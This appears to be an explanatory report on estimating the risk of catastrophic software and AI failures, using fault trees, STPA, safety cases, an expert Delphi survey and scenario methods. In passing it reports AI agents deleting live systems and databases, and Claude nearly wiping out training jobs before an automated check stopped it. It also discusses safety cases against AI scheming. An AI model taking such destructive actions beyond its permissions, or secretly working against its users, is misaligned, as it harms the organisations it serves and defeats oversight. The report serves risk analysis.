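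Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014), in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, made a later count from newspapers and magazines. They collected 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch", grouped them into stories and read a sample. In the sample, 3,977 stories concerned software, and 47 of those reported a total of at least 1,691 deaths. They estimated that the whole collection held about 35,000 software stories, and scaled up the death count in proportion, to about 15,000.

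That estimate is probably much too high. The sample included every story with six or more articles, and an accident that kills 200 people gets far more coverage than that. Scaling up assumes that the little-reported stories outside the sample were just as deadly. The count of 1,691 is more reliable, although it covers only English-language news, and journalists may blame software before investigators have finished.

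Neither count gives a rate. MacKenzie pointed out that calculating one would also require knowing how many hours people had flown in computerised aircraft or worked near robots, and how often similar accidents happened without computers. He could say only that computers had not been a major cause of death compared with, for example, road accidents, which killed 4,274 people in Britain in 1992 alone.

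### What a list of AI failures can add

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, many of them from the news, about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Engineers can search it for earlier failures of systems like the one they are building. But a rise in entries is hard to interpret. It may reflect only more interest from journalists, and if reports double while the use of AI triples, each use has become safer. The database also misses failures that companies don't disclose. The public learned of the deletion by Kiro only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

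Sorting failures by type can help show which precautions would have worked. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) labels each failure by its consequences, how far people intended it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of development that introduced the problem. For example, it classes the Therac-25 overdoses as physical harm to individuals that was negligent and preventable "with some difficulty". Here "negligent" means nobody foresaw the failure but somebody could have.

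They admit that such labels are partly subjective. The CrowdStrike crash, for instance, might seem "trivially preventable" to one person but not to another. Their examples range from fatal car crashes to a robot vacuum cleaner that spread dog mess around a house, so counting entries is a poor way to measure harm.

Their scheme has no single category for bad updates, although an older list by Neumann, which they quote, has a category that includes "faulty upgrades". Theirs divides a product's life into concept, design, development, testing, operation and decommissioning, and a bad update could fall under several of these. A researcher using their scheme could not easily find out how often updates cause accidents.

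### Seventy years without a million deaths

In roughly 70 years of practical computing, no software accident has killed a million people. If such an accident has the same probability p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, as it was for test machines in a staged rollout. To find the highest value of p that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians often look for the one that would produce such a lucky run only 5% of the time:

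(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 70 years this gives an upper bound of about 4% a year. The true figure could be one in a million. But 70 years without such an accident are not enough to rule out 4%, and at that rate the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be about a third.

A different formula gives a single estimate. The reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider someone who starts with no idea how often a method succeeds and then sees n successes in n attempts. That person should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

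(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule of succession turns 70 years without a disaster into a 1/72 chance of one next year, or about 1.4%. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year, which hardly anyone in the 1950s could have believed. Much of the 1.4% comes from this starting assumption.

The early years should also count for less than recent ones, because the few computers in use in 1956 controlled too little to kill a million people. If only the last 20 years are comparable with today, the upper bound rises to about 14%.

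### From $10 billion to $100 billion

There is more evidence about financial losses, because expensive failures are more common than deadly ones. In a random sample of 100 stories, Ko and colleagues found 28 that reported a financial loss. The median loss was $7.7 million and the largest was $7 billion, about 900 times as much. Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large values are rare but much more common than they would be for something like human height.

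A common model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). The larger the exponent α, the faster this chance falls as x grows. The chance of a loss above $100 billion, the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, is 10^(−α) times the chance of a loss above $10 billion.

Of the nine failures, only the 737 MAX is known to have cost more than $10 billion. If we take that as a rate of one such failure every 15 years, the model gives the following results.

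| α | Share of $10 billion failures that exceed $100 billion | Average time between $100 billion failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 47 years |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 150 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 470 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,500 years |

Without a heavy tail, failures above $100 billion would be much rarer. If the chance of exceeding a given cost halved with each extra $10 billion, for instance, only 1 in 512 of these failures would exceed $100 billion, and the average wait for one would be about 7,700 years.

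The exponent is hard to estimate because it depends on the largest losses, and there are very few of them. For k losses above a minimum m, the usual estimate is

α = k / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₖ/m)].

Three of the nine failures have estimated costs above $5 billion: $18 billion for the 737 MAX, about $7 billion for Microsoft 365 and $5.4 billion for CrowdStrike. These give an α of about 1.8, so 1 in 59 failures above $10 billion would exceed $100 billion. If CrowdStrike's worldwide cost was $10 billion, α falls to 1.3 and the share rises to 1 in 20.

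The small number of cases matters even more. The standard error of α is roughly α/√k, or about 1.0 here, so values from 0.75 to 2.8 are quite plausible, which correspond to probabilities from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. The three losses are also not a random sample, and nobody knows whether a power law still holds for losses much larger than any so far. The data don't show whether the danger is serious or remote, but they make it unwise to assume that the worst failure so far is close to the worst possible.

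### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing can hardly make up for a short record when software must be extremely reliable. Some critical aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain that 95% confidence in such a rate requires three billion hours without a failure. This is the 3/n rule again, with hours in place of years. Running one copy of the program for that long would take about 342,000 years.

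Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a program required to fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. If it failed at exactly that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Extrapolating from the bugs already found does not help much. For one experimental program, this method predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

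Extra testing also has diminishing returns, because the most troublesome faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across 8.5 million computers, the number that CrowdStrike crashed, such a fault would cause an error about every five hours.

By the same arithmetic, 8.5 million computers running day and night accumulate three billion hours of testing in 15 days, but by then every customer has the software. The result also holds only if future inputs follow exactly the same pattern as past ones. CrowdStrike's mismatched template caused no crashes for months, until one new file changed the input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe another program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and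 the program soon stopped working properly.

A software update can introduce a worse fault than the one it repairs, so evidence about the old version does not fully carry over to the new one. If a million computers receive a new version every week, each version runs for a combined total of only 168 million hours before the next replaces it. Even with no failures, that supports a claim of no more than one failure in 56 million hours.

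Some researchers doubt that a failure rate is the right measure for software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware parts fail at random as they wear out, whereas software fails because of its design, so engineers should look for design faults instead. She thinks methods built for random failures suit AI even less. Butler and Finelli agree that software does not wear out, but note that its inputs arrive unpredictably, which makes its failures unpredictable too. Both arguments are sound. A failure rate describes a program in particular surroundings, and it can change suddenly if those surroundings change.

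These limits do not apply equally to every system. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), argues that engineers can measure reliability in some useful cases but probably not in all. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and can detect a wrong answer.

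Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether safety-critical software needs to be so reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood summarise one reason for doubt, which is that other safeguards may prevent a failure from becoming an accident, and that repairing faults once they appear limits the total number of accidents. The 737 MAX fits this argument better than CrowdStrike's update does, because the update reached millions of machines at once.

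### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Another way to avoid impractically long testing is to have several teams write the same program separately, then use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then claim extreme reliability after testing each version for a reasonable time.

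In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to Butler and Finelli's summary, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and each version failed on 0.07% of them on average. Two such versions would both fail on about one input in two million if their failures were independent. The versions failed together far more often than independent failures would, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

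Programmers sometimes make the same mistake, but versions can fail together even if their mistakes are unrelated, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 7% of those and never on the rest. Each version still fails on 0.07% of all inputs, but two versions now fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.000049,

or about one input in 20,000. That is 100 times as often as independence would predict.

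Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Other researchers later confirmed the main result. In later experiments, separate versions improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if they had failed independently.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap that people are trying the method again. These versions may be even less independent, because different AI models often make the same errors. A company that wants to use voting should measure how often its versions fail together, though ordinary testing can miss rare shared failures. Butler and Finelli give an example in which 100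 years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, even though the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than its engineers believed.

### The year 2000

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. This was a common-cause fault in a huge number of systems, and people knew when it would take effect. Some predicted failures of power, banking and transport. Governments and companies spent several years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. The aftermath was the biggest story in Ko and colleagues' collection, with 17,193 articles, but few of the consequences were serious.

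One explanation is that the repairs worked. Programmers found and corrected real date faults, and some of the faults they missed did harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The other explanation is that the alarm was exaggerated. Italy and South Korea did much less than the United States, as did many small businesses, yet they also had few serious problems. Consultants who sold repairs had a reason to encourage fear. But the comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because those that started late could use software that suppliers had already corrected, and many of them relied less on old computer systems.

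The quiet New Year itself hardly helps to decide between the explanations, because both predict it. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that the danger was serious. If it was serious, repairs had a 90% chance of preventing a disaster, and if it was exaggerated, there was a 99% chance that nothing much would happen. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger had been serious is

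0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%.

A better test would be to set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and see what fails. Results from thousands of power stations, banks and hospitals would show how much harm the repairs prevented.

Without the Y2K repairs, there would probably have been many more wrong bills, stopped payments and broken services, perhaps enough to cause a serious economic loss. A general collapse was much less likely, because many date errors would have been inconvenient rather than dangerous, and staff could have worked around some of them. Y2K is also a poor model for a sudden bad update, because people knew what the fault was and when it would occur, whereas CrowdStrike's engineers did not know their update had a fault.

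### Whether AI makes the old rates useless

People have claimed before that new technology would make the past a poor guide. MacKenzie did so in his 1994 study because computers were becoming more common, more complex and more important to safety. A year earlier, Butler and Finelli had predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and checked life-critical systems. The 737 MAX crashes fit their warning, but air travel as a whole became much safer in the decades after it. This history gives some support to the view that AI will be one more change that engineers learn to manage.

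But MacKenzie thought so few people had died because designers did not trust computers and added mechanical locks, backup systems and other protection against software errors. If that is right, the old rates depend on people staying cautious. An AI agent with limited permissions, staged rollouts and tested backups may be no more dangerous than an engineer. If people remove those safeguards because the agent seems reliable, the old rates may no longer apply.

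AI could also make very large failures more common while reducing the total number of failures. Suppose it cut the rate of $10 billion failures from one every 15 years to one every 30, but lowered α from 1.5 to 1 because more systems shared the same models. The average time between $100 billion failures would fall from 470 years to 300. A study that measured only how often AI-written code fails would not show this increase.

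Waiting for large failures is a slow way to find out whether they have become more common. Suppose failures that cost more than $5 billion used to happen once every five years on average. The chance of two or more in the next five years is 26% if the rate hasn't changed and 59% if it has doubled. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, and then saw two or more such failures in that time, should be only about 69% confident that the rate had doubled.

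Smaller failures would provide evidence much sooner. The most useful figures would be how often AI agents cause outages compared with engineers doing the same kind of job, how many organisations each outage affects, and how long recovery takes. More outages hitting many organisations at once, or staff taking longer to restore services by hand, would be good evidence that the old rates are too low. If these figures stayed steady for several years while agents made most changes, there would be more reason to trust the old rates.

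Companies publish too little to make these comparisons well. MacKenzie recommended a system like civil aviation's, in which people can report near misses confidentially and without blame. Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than accidents. Anthropic reported one in which an automated check stopped Claude from wiping out training jobs, but one company's account isn't enough to tell how often near misses happen elsewhere.

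If we reject the older data and count only the last three years, the upper bound on the yearly chance of a million-death accident is 63%. A bound that high rules out very little, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Even a careful engineering argument may not make up for the missing data. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong.

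## How experts estimate the risk: hazard analysis, safety cases and expert panels

The record of past failures leaves the chance of a catastrophe very uncertain, so engineers also estimate risk by working out how a particular system could go wrong, and researchers ask experts what they expect. This section compares the methods using one invented example.

Suppose an AI agent manages the software in 200 hospitals. Suppliers send it about five updates a week. It decides when to install each one and reverses any that cause trouble. Two other AI models, from different companies, check every update before it is installed. The accident to prevent is a faulty update that makes the hospitals' computers show the wrong drug doses.

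### Fault trees and shared failures

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch system of an American nuclear missile. The analyst joins causes with AND when all of them must happen and with OR when any one is enough. In the hospitals, a faulty update reaches the wards if the first check misses it AND the second check misses it.

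Suppose each check misses one faulty update in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that defeats both. For example, both models may have learned from the same out-of-date guide to drug doses. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001,

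or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third model that had learned from the same guide would leave the figure at about one in 10,000, however good it was otherwise.

A tenth may be optimistic for AI models. If the two checks' errors were as correlated as those of the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, both checks would miss about one faulty update in 1,800. The second check would then catch less than half of the faulty updates that the first missed.

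A fault tree can also reveal a problem that has nothing to do with the quality of the checks. Suppose one update in 100 is an urgent security patch that skips both of them, and that urgent patches are as likely as others to be faulty. A faulty update now reaches the wards if it is urgent OR both checks miss it:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101.

About one faulty update in 100 gets through, and almost all of those are urgent patches. Better checks would make hardly any difference until the hospitals changed the emergency route.

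The formula that Srivastava and Sah applied to Knight Capital is in effect a small fault tree for AI decisions, because it multiplies the chance of an error by the chance that nothing stops it. Its weakness, as with other fault trees, is that the result depends on failure rates and degrees of independence that the analyst has to supply.

A fault tree also includes only the causes that somebody thought of, and it is poorly suited to accidents in which no part breaks. In October 2025, Amazon's two address-updating programs each worked as intended, but the order in which they finished caused the outage. An analyst looking for broken components could easily have missed this cause.

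### STPA and the control loop

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, developed a method for accidents of this kind. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and how each controller learns what its actions have done. For the hospitals, the loop runs like this:

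An IT manager sets the rules for an AI agent that installs, delays or reverses updates on hospital computers. The computers send crash and error reports back to the agent, which sends summaries to the IT manager.

For every action a controller can take, analysts ask how it could be unsafe. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Unsafe control action | Example in the hospitals |
|---|---|
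| The controller does not act when it should | The agent leaves an update in place although it shows wrong doses |
| The controller acts when it should not | The agent restarts a ward's computers while nurses are using them to give drugs |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent updates the list of drugs before the program that reads it |
| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent halts a rollback halfway, so two wards show doses in different units |

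The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The agent might leave a bad update in place because the computers report only crashes, so an update that made them show the wrong dose without crashing would appear to have worked. The remedy is to change what the computers report, for instance by having each ward calculate a few known doses after every update. A fault tree might never have led anyone to that remedy, because the agent, the computers and the monitoring all work as designed.

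An analyst who asked the same questions about Boeing's MCAS, including when it might wrongly push the nose down, would soon have had to consider a false sensor reading and what would then make the system stop.

STPA does not estimate probabilities or rank the unsafe actions it identifies, which can number in the hundreds for a large system. It works best when a controller has few possible commands. MCAS could do little except move the stabiliser, but an agent with broad access to a computer can take actions nobody listed, as Kiro reportedly did when it deleted a live system. The hospitals could limit their agent to installing, delaying and reversing updates, which would make it safer and easier to analyse.

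Researchers have begun to try STPA on AI agents. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied it to a published outline of a safety case for controlling an AI agent, and found causes of harm that a less structured search could miss.

### What could support a figure of one in 40,000?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide one broad claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by tests or records. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. Britain has required a safety case for each offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

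Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried out a safety case on RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They examined the danger of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people using it. They chose scheming partly because they could build on a safety case Google DeepMind had already published. The danger of an agent writing bad code by mistake would need a separate argument.

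Suppose the hospitals' safety case has the same gap. It contains a long argument that the agent will not scheme, then allows for a one in 40,000 chance that any given update will harm a patient by mistake. The reasons for that figure are in a separate document. At five updates a week, that is about one harmful update every 150 years. What could the separate document contain?

Showing that updates are safe through a clean record alone would take far too long. By the 3/n rule, the hospitals would need about 120,000 updates without harm to be 95% confident, which would take 460 years. A fault in an update may well affect every hospital that installs it, so 200 hospitals installing the same update can be little better than one test. Counting each installation separately, at 1,000 a week, would cut the time to just over two years but could overstate the evidence.

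Planting faults is quicker. If both checks together miss one harmful update in 10,000, the target of one in 40,000 holds as long as no more than a quarter of updates would be harmful without them:

0.25 × 0.0001 = 0.000025.

That condition is easy to meet. Showing that the checks are that good is harder. Testers would have to plant about 30,000 harmful faults, all resembling real ones, and find that at least one check caught each fault. Checks in use today may be much worse. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check missed 11% and the human testers missed about 86%. Two hospital checks with those rates would together let through about 9.5% of harmful updates, even if they failed independently. No more than one update in 3,800 could then be harmful before the checks.

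The separate argument might also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case one update in 100 would harm someone. The overall chance of harm is then

0.99 × 0.000025 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000125,

or one in 8,000, five times the stated figure. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is bad, and more precise arithmetic within the argument would not reduce it. The hospitals would do better to pay somebody independent to attack it.

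Barrett and colleagues also worry that a safety case can convince someone who does not understand it. They expect this to happen more often because companies are under pressure to release AI systems quickly and AI tools can now write much of the paperwork. Their method is to check whether the argument is coherent, whether it rests on facts, whether it fits with what outsiders know, and whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that the two checks fail independently, for example, is a simplification that could go unnoticed and invalidate the result.

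Their method also tests whether the person who signs can explain the safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The hospitals' IT manager, for example, might have to predict what the agent would do if monitoring stopped halfway through an update. Barrett and colleagues designed these tests but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it isn't known whether people who pass make better decisions.

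The exercise did turn up practical problems. RobotCorp's plan depended partly on taking the agent out of service if it misbehaved, and Barrett and colleagues raise three concerns about timing. The company would take time to respond after noticing a problem, the agent may become more capable while the company still relies on the old argument, and code is already inside robots that customers have bought. The last concern also applies to the hospitals, because switching off the agent would not correct the doses on their screens. Barrett and colleagues also found that companies like RobotCorp need safety cases from the developers of the underlying models, and that developers do not currently supply them.

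Safety cases are prone to bias whatever their format, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. It is also easier to collect evidence for a claim than to look for a defeater, a reason the claim might not hold.

### Asking 272 experts

Hazard analysis and safety cases deal with a particular system, whereas the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered AI as a whole. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons, over the five years to September 2030.

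Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept these descriptions short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

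The hypothetical hospital accident would fall well below the catastrophic level of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On the scale, "hospitals unable to function" is an example of the middle level, "substantial", which also covers up to 99 casualties.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The intervals are for business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
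|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

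Two of the other risks are closest to a bad update or automated decision. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers AI systems that perform unreliably when conditions change, especially in critical uses. "Multi-agent risks" include cascading failures among interacting AI systems. Neither was among the five risks above 10%, so the average for each with mitigations must be between about 5% and 10%. Mitigations reduced the averages by at most about ten percentage points, so neither can have been much above 20% under business as usual. These are ranges for the averages, not confidence intervals.

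The experts' comments are more informative than their numbers. One expert thought that unreliable AI would mostly cause substantial harm, such as operational failures and poor decisions in healthcare or finance, and would cause a catastrophe only if fragile AI parts supported national infrastructure or defence without a backup. This closely resembles the argument about dependence and shared failures.

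The experts' comments also show that accidents are hard to assign to one category. An expert rating the risk that AI pursues its own goals cited a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database, and imagined the same thing happening to an aviation authority's passenger records. Another expert could reasonably have counted that as a lack of robustness, or as a multi-agent risk if several agents were involved. The study therefore has no single figure for the chance of a disastrous mistake by software.

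### How much weight the percentages can bear

Saeri and colleagues calculated the 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so the intervals show how much the average might change with a different draw of similar experts. The intervals would be just as narrow if the whole panel were too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's summary page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful, because one of its headings says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as though the experts had measured it.

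Averages can also hide disagreement. If 90 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and ten put it at 50%, the average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

although nine out of ten think it is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts did differ sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. The question's format may have pushed answers up as well, since people who see five boxes tend to put something in each. That could be part of the reason why even exposure to toxic content received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

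The average severity scores also need careful reading, because they can hide the chance of a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that each score is calculated by multiplying the five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5, by their probabilities and adding the results. An expert certain of substantial harm would give a score of 3, and so would an expert who expected a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. For very large failures, the probability of catastrophe is more useful than the average score.

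The results also depend on who is on the panel. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through other experts, and 163 of them took part. Others responded to a public form or to messages in professional networks. People worried about AI are more likely to build a career around its risks and to answer a long survey about them. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only 4% worked for a frontier AI company.

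Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. That makes their answers better informed, but someone who studies a danger for a living may overestimate it. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did. But 127 panellists claimed expertise in capability and robustness, and 109 in multi-agent risks, so the averages for these two risks don't depend on a handful of people.

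Experts on AI risk may not know the details of past accidents. One panellist, writing about the danger of AI systems that nobody can interpret, cited the Boeing crashes as an example of deaths caused by AI. But MCAS followed fixed rules, which engineers could read.

Delphi studies keep answers anonymous so that experts don't just defer to a famous colleague. Experts can still influence one another through the reasons they share, as the method intends. In the third round, the experts saw the panel's comments on severity along with AI-generated summaries of them. A summary that gave too much weight to one view could have caused a small common-cause failure in the survey by moving many answers in the same direction.

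Nor can anyone simply combine the 24 figures. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But if the same event fit all 18 descriptions, the combined chance would still be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, a race between companies could lead to an unreliable model, and experts could have counted the resulting disaster under both headings.

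Saeri and colleagues found their panel's answers broadly consistent with forecasting websites' estimates "within an order of magnitude", so a panel's 10% might correspond to a website's 1%. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but some of their questions were about disasters that kill 800 million people instead of one million.

The study's other findings depend less on exact probabilities. The experts thought the public and AI users were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and that developers of general-purpose models and governments were the most responsible for reducing those risks. They rated hospitals and social care highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI. The patients in the invented hospitals fit this pattern, because a wrong dose would harm them but they have no say in how the agent installs updates.

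The ranking of overreliance also depended heavily on the question. It came eighth out of 24 when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. The experts may have worried more about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale does not capture well.

### Dark Speculation

A Delphi panel rates a list of dangers written in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) aims to find dangers missing from such lists. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. It proposes writing detailed scenarios to keep moving events from the third group into the second, then having insurance specialists estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

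They take the idea from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One of its scenarios describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and gives the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues would do something similar for AI, over and over:

1. An agency writes one detailed scenario.
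2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates its probability and cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the total risk, publishes it with the scenario, and starts again.

For the invented hospitals, the agency might describe a supplier that begins recording doses in micrograms instead of milligrams. The agent installs the change in all 200 hospitals at the start of a holiday weekend. Every computer stays online, so monitoring shows nothing wrong, and few senior pharmacists are at work to notice. Suppose the underwriters expect this once in 200 years, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected loss is

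0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does not write scenarios and notices each imaginable danger only with probability π. On average that analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × yearly probability × cost.

If π is 0.2, the shortfall in this case is $4 million a year. It comes from leaving dangers out, even if the analyst would have estimated the cost of each one correctly.

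This part of the mathematics proves less than it seems to, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the ordinary analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk, which nobody knows. If the underwriters put the hospital accident at once in 200 years when it is really once in 20,000, the analyst who ignored it would be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is no "reality check" without a real catastrophe. They allow for errors in the estimated costs but assume that these average out to zero. Underwriters who use the same models or read the same alarming news could all be wrong in the same direction, and more rounds would not correct that.

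The terrorism exercise also supports only half of the proposal, since insurers are mainly asked to estimate losses. Insurers are good at estimating the cost of a bomb at a known street corner, but it is much harder to estimate how often AI agents will give 200 hospitals the wrong doses, and a realistic scenario helps little with that.

Detail makes a scenario's probability harder to judge, because each added detail makes the scenario sound more plausible but lowers its probability. If a scenario has six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. An accident that started on an ordinary Tuesday would not match a scenario set on a holiday, though it could be just as bad. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of a family of similar accidents, and they can't add the estimates for families that overlap,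 because that would count some accidents twice.

The proposal's best feature is that one group writes the scenario and another judges its probability. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to believe in it. A sceptical underwriter can accept that the scenario is possible and still give it a tiny probability, so the process could calm exaggerated fears as well as draw attention to neglected risks.

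Detailed scenarios also help with prevention. Carpenter and colleagues look for points in each scenario where a different action would have avoided the loss. The hospitals could stop the agent from changing drug records just before a holiday, or have it reject any update that alters a dose by a factor of 1,000. They could do both without agreeing on whether the accident would happen once in 200 years or once in 20,000.

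The process has other limits, most of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Writers may prefer dramatic events, such as a machine going rogue, to dull ones, such as a wrong unit. The basic model treats catastrophes as separate, random events, although one failure can cause another. Publishing scenarios might help malicious people, or help AI systems choose harms that humans aren't watching for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some private.

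### Which estimates anyone can check

| Method | What it needs | What it would give the hospitals | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Known causes, failure rates and the share of failures in common | The chance that a faulty update gets through | Plant faults and count those that both checks miss |
| STPA | A map of controllers, their actions and what they can observe | Rules for the agent and better monitoring | See whether later accidents were on the list |
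| Safety case | Evidence for each claim, and reviewers who try to defeat it | An argument for or against using the agent | Test the smaller claims, since the main one could take centuries |
| Delphi study | A suitable panel and a clear scale of harm | An average opinion about AI in general | Compare the answers with events up to September 2030 |
| Dark Speculation | Scenario writers and independent underwriters | An expected loss and ideas for preventing it | Compare estimates with real losses, if the event ever happens |

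The hospitals would benefit most from using STPA and a fault tree together. STPA could show that nobody is monitoring doses, and the fault tree could show how much the emergency route adds to the risk. An average risk estimate for AI in general would help them much less, although a government deciding which dangers to study first might find it more useful than 200 hospital safety cases.

The Delphi forecasts have a deadline and a scale, whereas Gartner's prediction of a national shutdown by 2028 has only a deadline. The Delphi forecasts will still be hard to score, because someone will have to decide whether AI caused a particular $100 billion loss, and whether democracy or privacy has suffered harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. Five years without any of these events would also do little to show that the forecasts were wrong. If 24 independent risks each had a 10% chance of happening,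 there would be an 8% chance that none did, and a far higher chance if the risks overlapped heavily.

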